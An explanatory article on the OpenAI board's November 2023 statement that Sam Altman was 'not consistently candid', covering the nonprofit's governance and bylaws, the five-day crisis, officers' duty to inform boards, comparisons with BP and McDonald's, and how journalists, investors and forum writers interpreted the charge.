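# The OpenAI board's "not consistently candid" statement of November 2023

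## Who removed Sam Altman, and what did they announce?

Sam Altman was a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed him. In a short announcement that day, the board said it had done so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. Over the following days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Late on 21 November, OpenAI agreed to take him back under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

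By design, three of those four owned no part of the company, and the people who did had not appointed any of them to the board.

### How a nonprofit board came to control the company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any task a human can, without pressure to earn a return. Funders had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. By 2019 they had realized that training large AI systems takes enormous computing power, more than donations would pay for.

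In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake (OpenAI 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at a time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

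Investors accepted these terms in writing. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of the companies in the group. On its cover, OpenAI warned members that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that the company might never make one. The nonprofit had no shares, so no shareholders could vote its directors out.

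The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) found no simple answer to the question of whom the directors were accountable to. OpenAI says in its Charter, which sets out its principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and humanity cannot easily go to court to enforce one. The directors also owed their corporation the ordinary duties of any nonprofit's directors, and neither obligation put investors first.

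By late 2023 a great deal of money depended on this board. Kylie Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, put OpenAI's valuation at $29 billion in April of that year and at $80 billion to $90 billion in a share sale then under discussion. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no seat on the board. (OpenAI has since replaced the structure. In October 2025 its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the for-profit business and hold equity in it worth about $130 billion.)

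### The rules for removing a director

OpenAI's bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, and a copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. Under the bylaws, the directors are also the corporation's "members", who elect and remove directors. The members may remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They can do this without a meeting or prior notice if the number who sign a written consent would be enough to win a vote with every member present. On a board of six, that means four signatures.

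The rules are stricter for the board's own business, which includes dismissing officers such as the chief executive. A special meeting requires at least 48 hours' notice to each director, and the board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. The majority of four could still have dismissed the chief executive without warning. They could first have signed a members' consent removing the other two directors, and then, as the entire board, dismissed him by unanimous written consent. This is a reading of the rules and may not match what the four signed.

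The members had probably also amended the January 2016 bylaws by 2019, because the bylaws allow at most seven directors and OpenAI listed eight that year. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still relied on the 2016 version to explain Altman's dismissal, and the events fit it.

### The six directors

Three of the prior board's six members worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), had joined the board in November 2018. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

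The board had been larger in March 2019, when its eight members included Holden Karnofsky, Shivon Zilis and Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the company. By November 2023 all three had left and Toner had joined. The BBC notes that departing directors often cited conflicts of interest.

The departures cut the board from eight members to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four. The three independent directors still needed one of the three insiders, and Sutskever joined them. Their four votes would not have been enough on the larger board.

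### The announcement

OpenAI (2023) published the statement on its website under the title *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. The phrase "not consistently candid" appears in the third of its seven paragraphs.

The board begins its statement by announcing that Altman "will depart as CEO" and leave the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, will serve as interim chief executive. In the second paragraph, the board praises Murati for her five years on the leadership team, her knowledge of the business, and her experience in AI governance and policy, and promises a formal search for a permanent successor.

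The board said Altman's departure followed a "deliberative review process", in which it concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors therefore no longer trusted him to run the company. Their complaint was about what he told them, and a person can fail to be candid without lying.

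In the fourth paragraph, the board restates its commitment to the mission, thanks Altman for his contributions to the founding and growth of OpenAI, and calls new leadership "necessary". The fifth lists only four directors. In the sixth, the board announces that Brockman will be "stepping down as chairman" and will keep his job at the company. The statement doesn't mention that he also lost his board seat, which readers could infer only from his absence from the list of directors.

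In the last paragraph of the statement, the board described OpenAI's structure. It recalled the founding of the nonprofit in 2015 and the restructuring of 2019, and said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. It added that, despite the company's growth, advancing the mission remained the board's "fundamental governance responsibility". The board thus explained its authority to act fairly fully, but gave its reasons for acting in two sentences. When reporters asked what the lack of candour concerned, OpenAI declined to answer, according to Matt O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

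### Five days in November

OpenAI works on Pacific Time (PT). Many American news outlets use Eastern Time (ET), which is three hours ahead, so they may date late-evening events a day later. Most of what is known about the first hours comes from a post by Brockman, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reprints in full. Brockman didn't give a time zone, but Tech Brew (2023) places his noon call in Pacific Time.

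- Thursday 16 November. In the evening Sutskever texts Altman and asks to talk at noon the next day. Murati learns of the decision the same night.
- Friday 17 November. At noon PT (3 p.m. ET) Altman joins a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever tells him that he is fired. At 12:19 p.m. PT Sutskever texts Brockman, and at 12:23 he sends him a link to a second call. OpenAI publishes the statement at about the same time. Microsoft hears a minute before the public does. Robison's news story carries the time 3:40 p.m. ET, forty minutes after Altman's call began. Murati takes over as interim chief executive, and within hours Brockman resigns.
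- Sunday 19 November. Altman and the board are in talks about his return. CNN (2023) reports a deadline of 5 p.m. PT (8 p.m. ET) for the board to accept his demands, and the talks fail. That night Sutskever tells staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, will be the new interim chief executive and that Altman is not coming back. The story by Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, carries the time 11:55 p.m. ET, or 8:55 p.m. PT. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research group at Microsoft.
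- Monday 20 November. Shear promises an independent investigation. OpenAI's employees circulate a letter in which they threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigns and reinstates him; they complain, among other things, that the directors have not backed up their charge. Brian Fung of CNN reports more than 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day the count is 747 out of 770 employees, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever writes in public that he "deeply regrets" his part, which leaves the three independent directors holding out.
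- Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November. OpenAI announces an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) puts that last announcement on Tuesday night, and Fortune (2023) puts it early on Wednesday morning. Both can be right because of the time difference between the coasts. Semafor's *Sam Altman is returning to OpenAI* (2023), which also gives Tuesday night, was updated at 1:56 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, which was 10:56 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. The formal reinstatement came a week later, on 29 November. Rachel Metz (2023) reported that day that Murati was again chief technology officer and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

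The board told Altman and Brockman little more on their calls than it told the public. Both men testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Altman said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not elaborate, according to Elizabeth Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. He told them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. Brockman's call lasted eight minutes and he got no reason, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

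### What the directors were in a position to know

Unlike most of Altman's critics, OpenAI's directors had a legal right to see its records. The bylaws let every director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, gives directors wider access than it gives stockholders, as Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) explains.

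The directors could also act on what they found. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the 2026 trial as an expert for Musk's side, which paid him $1,500 an hour. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of that role. The directors also knew at first hand what Altman had told them, because the communications described in the statement were addressed to them.

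It was harder for the directors to see what Altman had left out. A right to inspect records helps most when a director already suspects there is something to find. The bylaws require only one board meeting a year and protect directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so the board depends on officers to report fully. McCauley made much the same point in her testimony, saying that the structure worked only if OpenAI's leadership kept the board informed.

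Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). That supports the board's complaint. It also means that the independent directors, who worked full-time elsewhere, depended on other people for much of what they knew about daily life at OpenAI, including how Altman treated his colleagues.

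Unlike the other three directors who removed Altman, Sutskever had helped to found the company and was its chief scientist. Toner testified that the events leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. He was also the first of the four to say publicly that he regretted it.

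## What did the sentence assert, and what did it leave open?

In its one sentence about Altman's conduct, the board claimed that it had carried out a "deliberative review process", that he had not been consistently candid with it, and that this had hindered its work. These claims need to be tested separately, because directors can review a matter carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and a chief executive can keep something from a board without hindering its work.

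Read very literally, the sentence was only a report of what the board had concluded, so it could be accurate even if the directors had misjudged Altman. But they dismissed him over that conclusion, so it is fair to hold them responsible for whether it was correct.

### The review

The claim about the review is true if the directors gathered information about Altman and discussed it before deciding to remove him, rather than acting on a complaint that nobody had looked into. The board didn't say when the review began, who carried it out, what they read, whether lawyers helped, or whether Altman had a chance to answer.

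An outsider could check almost none of this on 17 November. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), citing a New York Times report, pointed out that Altman had still been representing OpenAI in public the day before, at a summit in San Francisco and an event in Oakland. He gave no sign that he was leaving. That suggests he knew of no review, but directors might keep a careful inquiry secret from its subject, or make a hasty decision without warning him. O'Brien's story for the Associated Press nevertheless opened by reporting that OpenAI had pushed Altman out after "a review found" him not consistently candid. O'Brien was relying on the board's word, as any reporter had to that day.

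A board can say it conducted a "review" without having investigated thoroughly. In October 2019 the directors of McDonald's learned that their chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was in a prohibited relationship with an employee, and they asked outside lawyers to investigate. The lawyers reported back eight days later. According to a 2023 ruling published by the Delaware Courts, they had questioned only Easterbrook and the employee, had not searched his company email or his devices, and had accepted his denial of any other such relationship. The directors kept no formal minutes of the meetings where they ordered the investigation and heard its results. The following July another employee came forward, and a more thorough investigation found at least three more relationships. Readers of OpenAI's announcement could not tell whether its board's review was more or less thorough than the first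 McDonald's investigation.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Candour here means telling a board what it needs to know, without being asked and without misleading it. A chief executive can fail to do this in several ways, which vary widely in how serious they are and how they could be proved.

Lying means saying something one believes to be false. Easterbrook's denial is a plain example, since he knew about the other relationships. To show that someone lied, an investigator must establish what the person said, what the facts were, and that the person knew them at the time.

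A person can also mislead with statements that are all true. In 2022 the board of the oil company BP looked into allegations about past relationships between its chief executive, Bernard Looney, and colleagues. He disclosed "a small number" of them. In September 2023, according to BP (2023), he accepted that he had not given details of all of them. Even if every relationship he disclosed was real, the list would have misled directors who took it to be complete. (He also gave the board assurances that BP later called inaccurate, so he may have made false statements too.) When the statements are all true, an investigator has to show what the speaker expected listeners to conclude, which is harder than showing that a statement was false.

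An officer can withhold information without making any statement. The legal scholar Z. Jill Barclift (2006), in *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor*, described officers who stay silent when they know their directors believe something false. To prove withholding, an investigator must show that the officer knew the fact, that it mattered to the board, and that the board didn't have it. There may be no email or minute to find, because the complaint is that the officer didn't write or say anything.

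The board's phrase covers all of this conduct, and "not consistently" doesn't narrow it much. A single lapse would literally make a person not consistently candid, though most readers would take the words to mean a pattern. The board didn't say how many occasions it meant or over what period. The charge concerned only what Altman told the board, not what he had told employees, investors or the public, and those were the only communications outsiders might have been able to check.

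The phrase's mild wording doesn't show how serious the conduct was. In BP's first announcement, Looney accepted that he was "not fully transparent". Three months later the company said he had "knowingly misled the board" and called it serious misconduct, and he stood to lose up to £32.4 million in pay (Hurst, 2023). *BP Focuses on Misleading Statements, Not Relationships* (2023) notes how much softer the earlier language was, though both statements concerned largely the same conduct. OpenAI's directors might have meant that Altman misled them just as deliberately, or only that he told them too little and too late.

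### What an officer owes a board

A chief executive can fail in the job without lying. In law, a corporation's officers are agents who act on behalf of the corporation, their principal, and their duties to it include a duty to inform. In January 2023, ten months before the dismissal, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* set out the standard rule. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, or should know, if the principal would wish to have them or if they are material to the agent's duties, unless revealing them would break a higher duty to somebody else.

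The rule does not require an officer to tell the board everything. Officers have to judge what the directors would want to know, and they can get this wrong in good faith. The missing example mattered partly because, without knowing which facts Altman had kept back, nobody could say whether the directors were entitled to them.

The Delaware Court of Chancery called gathering information and reporting it to the board "an indispensable part of an officer's job", and said that an officer who told the directors he had no such obligation would not hold the position for long. Legal liability requires more. A plaintiff who sues an officer for a failure of oversight must prove bad faith, and an earlier Delaware decision that the court cited required gross negligence or disloyalty before an officer was liable for failing to share information. A board can dismiss an officer without proving any of these.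 OpenAI's directors could therefore have had a sound reason to remove Altman even if he had broken no law, and they did not accuse him of breaking one.

An older case shows how wide that gap can be. In 2005 the same court found that Michael Eisner, the chief executive of Disney, had failed to keep his board informed about hiring a friend as the company's president, and had pressured the directors to approve his decisions. It still held that he had not breached his fiduciary duties. Barclift discussed the case as a sign that the law was underdeveloped. She found few Delaware decisions on what officers owed their directors, and argued that senior officers should have a duty to inform the board even when it had not asked.

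McDonald's and Disney have shareholders, whereas the board that dismissed Altman ran a nonprofit, but some legislatures have written the duty into nonprofit law too. The statute published by the Washington State Legislature requires an officer to tell a superior or the board any information within the officer's functions that the officer knows to be material to them. The District of Columbia's code, as reproduced by FindLaw, has nearly the same wording. Neither law governed OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, but they make it hard to argue that only companies with shareholders need informed directors.

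### The harm to the board's work

The third claim is true only if the directors made some decision badly, or could not make it, because of what he did or didn't tell them. For instance, a board that hears about a product after its release cannot weigh the risks beforehand. The claim would be false if the lapses concerned trivial matters, or if the directors had learned the same facts in time from someone else.

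The directors named no decision that had gone wrong. They may not have needed one in mind, because distrust itself hinders a board. Once directors have caught a chief executive holding things back, they have to check whatever he tells them. That is harder for directors who don't work at the company, and three of these four did not. On that reading, though, the claim that the board was hindered adds little to the charge that Altman wasn't candid, since almost any board that had stopped trusting its chief executive could say the same. The next sentence, which said the board no longer had confidence in Altman, was the only one that outsiders had little reason to doubt, because the directors had just dismissed him.

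### A harsh statement with little in it

Companies rarely speak this way about a departing chief executive. Tayan (2017), in *Retired or Fired*, describes the usual boilerplate, in which the executive has told the board of an "intention to retire", the board is thankful, and there may be a line about spending more time with family. He discusses a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is that an executive was forced out, based partly on the language of the announcement. The average across 226 departures in late 2016 and early 2017 was 5, so in a typical case readers could not tell whether the executive had left voluntarily.

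*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a later report by exechange, the firm behind that score, covers 2,705 chief executive departures from large listed US companies between 2017 and 2025. About 31% of the announcements gave no reason, and about 19% cited a succession plan already under way. Only 1.6% of the chief executives, 44 people, left amid allegations of misconduct, and in 14 of those cases the company mentioned a violation of its standards without specifying it. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose that its chief executive has left, but generally not why. As a privately held company, OpenAI could easily have said less than it did.

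OpenAI's board used some of the customary language, writing that Altman would "depart" rather than that it had fired him, and thanking him. These courtesies made the accusation stand out more. Daring Fireball called the statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards and added that there was no word yet on the reason. Fortune (2023) wrote of an "unexplained sin". *Botched Comms About Altman's Departure from OpenAI* (2023), published the next day on the business-communication blog that covered BP, said the statement "doesn't say much", but quoted a Wall Street Journal writer who found it "unusually candid". Both descriptions are right, because the board openly accused Altman but did not say what he had done.

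The closest comparison is BP's announcement two months earlier, which also concerned a chief executive who had not been open with his board. BP said the matter involved personal relationships with colleagues, though it did not identify them. It gave the month in which the first allegations reached the board, said that outside lawyers had helped review them, described the assurances Looney had given, and reported his admission that they were incomplete. Readers therefore knew enough about the conduct to disagree with BP's board about how serious it was. OpenAI's sentence did not give readers enough information to do the same.

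### An invented example

Some arithmetic with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. The four explanations stand in for the many that people proposed at the time.

Suppose an outsider hears of Altman's removal before reading the statement and gives each of the four explanations a prior probability, meaning how likely it seems at that point. The outsider then reads the statement and estimates how likely the board would have been to use that wording if each explanation were true. This estimate is called the likelihood. Using Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all four products. The result is the posterior probability, which is how likely the outsider should now consider that explanation.

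The likelihoods for the board's wording are close together. "Not consistently candid" fits a pattern of misleading colleagues slightly better than it fits the other explanations. But directors could also have used the phrase if they had discovered hidden losses, or if they had simply fallen out with their chief executive and wanted a respectable reason for removing him. The products are 0.24, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50.

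The outsider now starts again from the same priors, but with a different statement. The board says that on a certain date Altman assured the directors that a named colleague had approved a plan, when the colleague had not. Anyone can check this claim by asking the colleague. The products are now 0.12, 0.002, 0.015 and 0.005, which sum to 0.142.

| Explanation (invented) | Prior | Likelihood of the actual wording | Posterior | Likelihood of the specific statement | Posterior |
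|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of misleading colleagues | 40% | 0.6 | 48% | 0.3 | about 85% |
| Hidden financial wrongdoing | 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Hidden danger from a model | 15% | 0.4 | 12% | 0.1 | about 11% |
| Factional dispute | 25% | 0.4 | 20% | 0.02 | about 4% |

The vague statement changes the probability of each explanation by at most eight percentage points and leaves the probability of financial wrongdoing unchanged. The specific statement leaves the outsider fairly sure what happened. Yet every likelihood is lower in the second case, because a board is always less likely to say one particular thing than to say something general. How much the probabilities change depends on the ratios between the likelihoods. The vague wording is at most one and a half times as likely under one explanation as under another, while the specific statement is thirty times as likely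 under a pattern of misleading as under financial wrongdoing. The severity of the language matters only where it makes some explanations more likely than others.

The example doesn't account for who made the statement. Three of the four directors held no equity in OpenAI, and the fourth had co-founded it. A reader who trusted them might think they were unlikely to misrepresent a factional quarrel as a lack of candour, and might cut that likelihood from 0.4 to 0.1. The probability of a factional dispute then falls to about 6%, and the other three explanations rise to about 56%, 24% and 14%, in the same proportion to one another as before. Trust in the directors could therefore persuade this reader that Altman had kept something from them, but it wouldn't help the reader work out what it was.

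## How did outsiders read the statement at the time?

Outsiders disagreed about how serious the accusation was, as well as about what lay behind it. The technology journalist Kara Swisher thought the board was "calling someone a liar essentially", as she put it to Satya Nadella in an interview for her podcast, On With Kara Swisher (2023). A writer on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about the dangers of AI, also took the sentence to mean that Altman had lied about something material. On the EA Forum, another writer objected that the board hadn't mentioned deception or personal misconduct. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.)

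### Guesses about the reason

Many people first suspected a scandal. On 17 November, Fortune reported widespread speculation on X about what Altman had done. One EA Forum member later admitted assuming "a sex scandal or embezzlement or something". The main evidence for a scandal was the severity of the statement.

Bettors on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, thought Altman was unlikely to face criminal charges soon. According to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023), a contract on whether he would be charged by 30 November was trading at one cent on the dollar on 20 November, which implies a probability of about 1%. This is weak evidence against misconduct, because prosecutors rarely bring charges within two weeks. Polymarket users also put his chance of being chief executive again by the end of the year at about 10% the day before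 OpenAI agreed to take him back.

One EA Forum member doubted that the statement referred to Altman's private life, arguing that the directors would hardly have described such a matter as "hindering" their work. Hidden financial wrongdoing would have fitted the wording better, but the people who suspected it had no evidence.

Reporters' sources gave a different explanation, a quarrel over how fast OpenAI was developing and selling its technology. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), updated over the first weekend, collects many of the early reports. Swisher's sources described a "misalignment" between the people at OpenAI who cared most about the nonprofit mission and those who cared most about profit, and put Sutskever at the centre of the dispute. Swisher added that Altman had pushed "too far, too fast" at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where he announced a store for customised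 versions of ChatGPT. The Information, a technology news site, also reported concern that he was neglecting safety. Bloomberg had a similar account from an unnamed source, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*.

A disagreement about speed would not by itself explain the word "candid", because a chief executive can disagree with directors and still tell them everything. An EA Forum writer suggested that Altman might have misled his more cautious colleagues by repeatedly promising to take precautions later, then acting as if he had promised nothing. The writer had no inside knowledge and recognized that this would be hard to prove, because Altman could always reply that he had meant to act when the time came. Swisher's report late on the Friday night was closer to the board's complaint. She wrote that the directors who had voted against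 Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong". She thought this sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive and asked for specifics.

On X, many people accused effective altruists of staging a coup. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of one of its British charities. An EA Forum member pointed out that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of effective altruist causes, and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. These ties made it likely that some directors worried about advanced AI, but they were poor evidence that anyone had acted on the movement's behalf. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes needed, and reporters were already naming Sutskever as the instigator.

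At a meeting after the dismissal, at least two OpenAI employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript that The Information obtained. He said he could see why they had chosen the word, but he disagreed and described the dismissal as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

Other people suspected self-interest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Not consistently candid*, recalled a popular theory that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because his company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe, which OpenAI's new store might have hurt. Altman rejected the theory after he returned.

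Altman's ventures outside OpenAI offered an explanation that fitted the board's wording better. The Information reported that on the morning of his dismissal he had been talking to semiconductor executives, including some from the chip designer Arm, about new chips that would make AI models cheaper. It could not tell whether he was acting for OpenAI or for a separate company. SiliconANGLE suggested that the directors might have dismissed him because the venture was separate and he had not kept them informed. On 20 November Fortune (2023) still listed this "secretive plan" as a possible cause, alongside the dispute over safety. Any board would want to know that its chief executive was starting a business that might sell to the company, but nobody had shown that OpenAI's directors didn't know.

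The most alarming explanation was that a technical discovery had frightened the directors. It spread after Reuters reported on 22 November that researchers had warned them of a breakthrough called Q*. Earlier, an EA Forum member had wondered about Altman's remark that OpenAI had created AGI "internally". Another member recognised it as a throwaway joke Altman had made on Reddit.

### What the denials ruled out

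Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, was the first to deny that Altman had been fired for wrongdoing, in a memo to staff on Saturday 18 November. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) prints the memo in full. Lightcap wrote that the dismissal was "definitively" not a reaction to "malfeasance", or to anything about "our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the cause "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

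Lightcap was not a director, and his account was second-hand. In the same memo he wrote that the announcement had surprised the executives and that they were still talking to the board to understand its reasons. He also softened the board's charge that Altman had lacked candour by describing a breakdown in communication, for which both sides can be at fault.

The four directors put the blame back on Altman the next night. They stood by their decision in a memo to staff, saying that his "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*, a reprint from The New York Times. The memo nearly repeated the original sentence and still gave no example.

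At about 1 a.m. in San Francisco on Monday 20 November, the new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear (2023), posted a long statement on X. In a postscript, he said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and their reasoning was "completely different from that". He also said he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He did not say what the board's reasoning was, and one of the early replies asked him for it.

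Shear had asked the directors themselves, so on this point he was a better witness than Lightcap. But he was also trying to keep the company together, and he needed to reassure its staff and customers that it would go on selling products. A LessWrong writer pointed to the word "specific", arguing that Shear would have left it out if safety had played no part at all. One adjective in a post written at one in the morning is weak evidence for that. Still, the directors could have lost trust in Altman partly over how he dealt with safety matters, and Shear's denial of a specific disagreement about safety would still be true.

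On 21 November, in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), an unnamed person familiar with the directors' thinking described their growing doubts about whether Altman was being fully candid. The person said that no single incident or recent leap in the technology's capabilities was behind the dismissal. On 29 November, an unnamed source told Semafor that neither the technology's risks nor the pace of its progress had led the directors to act, and that they had never received a letter about Q*.

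| Explanation | Lightcap, 18 November | Shear, 20 November | Unnamed sources, 21 and 29 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal or financial misconduct | Denied "malfeasance" | Not mentioned | No single incident |
| Quarrel over speed and products | Denied a link to business or safety practices | Denied a specific disagreement on safety; said the board supported commercial products | Denied worry about the pace of progress |
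| Coup by effective altruists | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside ventures | Unclear, since "our" practices may not include Altman's own businesses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Frightening discovery | Denied a link to safety practices | Denied only a specific disagreement on safety | Denied any recent leap, and any letter about Q* |

Even if the dispute was not about the subjects named in the denials, Altman could have been less than candid about any of them. If a director had caught him hiding a business interest or misreporting a safety check, that director could truthfully have said that the problem was trust rather than business or safety.

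### Investors, staff and forum writers

Investors paid little attention to the accusation. By Saturday, Vinod Khosla had announced that his firm, an OpenAI investor, wanted Altman back and would "back him in whatever he does next", according to The Washington Post. Thrive Capital, another investor, was lobbying for his return, and by several accounts Microsoft was too. They could hardly have investigated the charge in a day. They knew Altman and had money at stake, and were willing to support him without knowing what he had done.

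Stock prices do not clearly show how investors read the statement either. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the Friday, erasing nearly $47 billion of market value according to Fortune. News that the company was hiring Altman added about $56 billion, according to On With Kara Swisher. Worry about losing Altman and his team would explain these movements at least as well as any view of his honesty.

Microsoft would not comment on the charge on the first day, but by Monday Nadella was openly discounting it. "I've not been told about anything", he said in a television interview reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023). He said the board had mentioned nothing that Altman did "other than some breakdown in communications", much the same phrase Lightcap had used. Nadella told Swisher that he had not really engaged with the board over the weekend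 and that D'Angelo was the only director he knew. That he had not heard of any wrongdoing was therefore weak evidence that there was none, but it showed that the directors had not made their case to the partner with the most power to help or hurt them.

OpenAI's employees knew Altman far better than the public did, and most of them sided with him in a letter threatening to leave. The source who spoke to Axios said the board had expected outside resistance but had not expected staff to oppose it almost unanimously. Even so, employees did not necessarily understand why Altman had been removed. A week after his return, a senior employee told Semafor that staff had heard "repeatedly" that the dispute was not mainly about AI safety, but had not heard what it was about. Some had begun looking for jobs at competitors even after his return was certain.

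Writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum read the sentence most closely, and many initially sympathized with the directors. Several argued that a board would not make such an unusual accusation without good grounds, and urged others to wait. This argument became harder to defend after Lightcap's memo. One EA Forum member wrote that if there had been no malfeasance, the directors had "taken a shot without any ammunition". Others were angry on behalf of the effective altruism movement, because people on X were blaming it for a decision that nobody would explain. A few kept defending the board, arguing that its duty was to the mission, whatever the company was worth.

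### The first detailed reporting

On 21 November, The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reported that Altman and the directors had been bickering for more than a year, and that for months they could not agree on who should fill the board's vacancies. Altman had tried to push Toner off the board because he thought a research paper she had co-written was critical of OpenAI. Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the directors.

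*Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner co-wrote, came out in October 2023. It said the excitement over ChatGPT might have set off a "race to the bottom" in AI safety, and praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. In an email seen by the Times, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner. According to Futurism's summary, he said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company.

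The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the Times's reporting was the first he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". He also highlighted an earlier episode in which, according to three people the Times spoke to, a senior scientist and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. The scientist formed Anthropic in 2021. If the three people were right, distrust of Altman inside OpenAI predated ChatGPT, the developer conference and the chip venture.

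The Toner episode did not at first explain the word "candid". A chief executive who openly tries to remove a director may be threatening the board's independence, but he isn't hiding anything, and a LessWrong writer found it odd that the board would call such an attempt a lack of candour. Charles Duhigg's report in The New Yorker in early December supplied a connection. According to The Decoder, Duhigg's source, who was unnamed and the only one for this claim, said that Altman had pitted the directors against one another to get Toner out. If he did this by misleading them, he was not candid with the board.

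Opinion moved the same way on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described a market there on why the board had fired Altman. At first, users added so many overlapping answers that the prices were meaningless. One user entered the board's own phrase, and the market's organiser disqualified it. By 4 December, the leading answers, apart from "we won't know", were nearly all versions of the claim that the directors thought Altman was manipulating them to get rid of Toner. In a separate market with fewer, mutually exclusive answers, traders also thought the attempt to remove a director was a more likely reason than the discovery of AGI. Manifold's users had been reading the same articles as everyone else, so their agreement shows how opinion moved but adds little independent evidence about why Altman was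 fired.

In early December, Marcus argued that the best-supported theory was now one most people had dismissed, that the board meant what it said. He admitted that Swisher's hostile view of the directors had half persuaded him for a while. New reporting and the way the crisis ended changed his mind. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman and Brockman gave up theirs, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much if there were nothing to the complaint. But Altman was getting his job back, and he may have made the concessions to end the crisis quickly.

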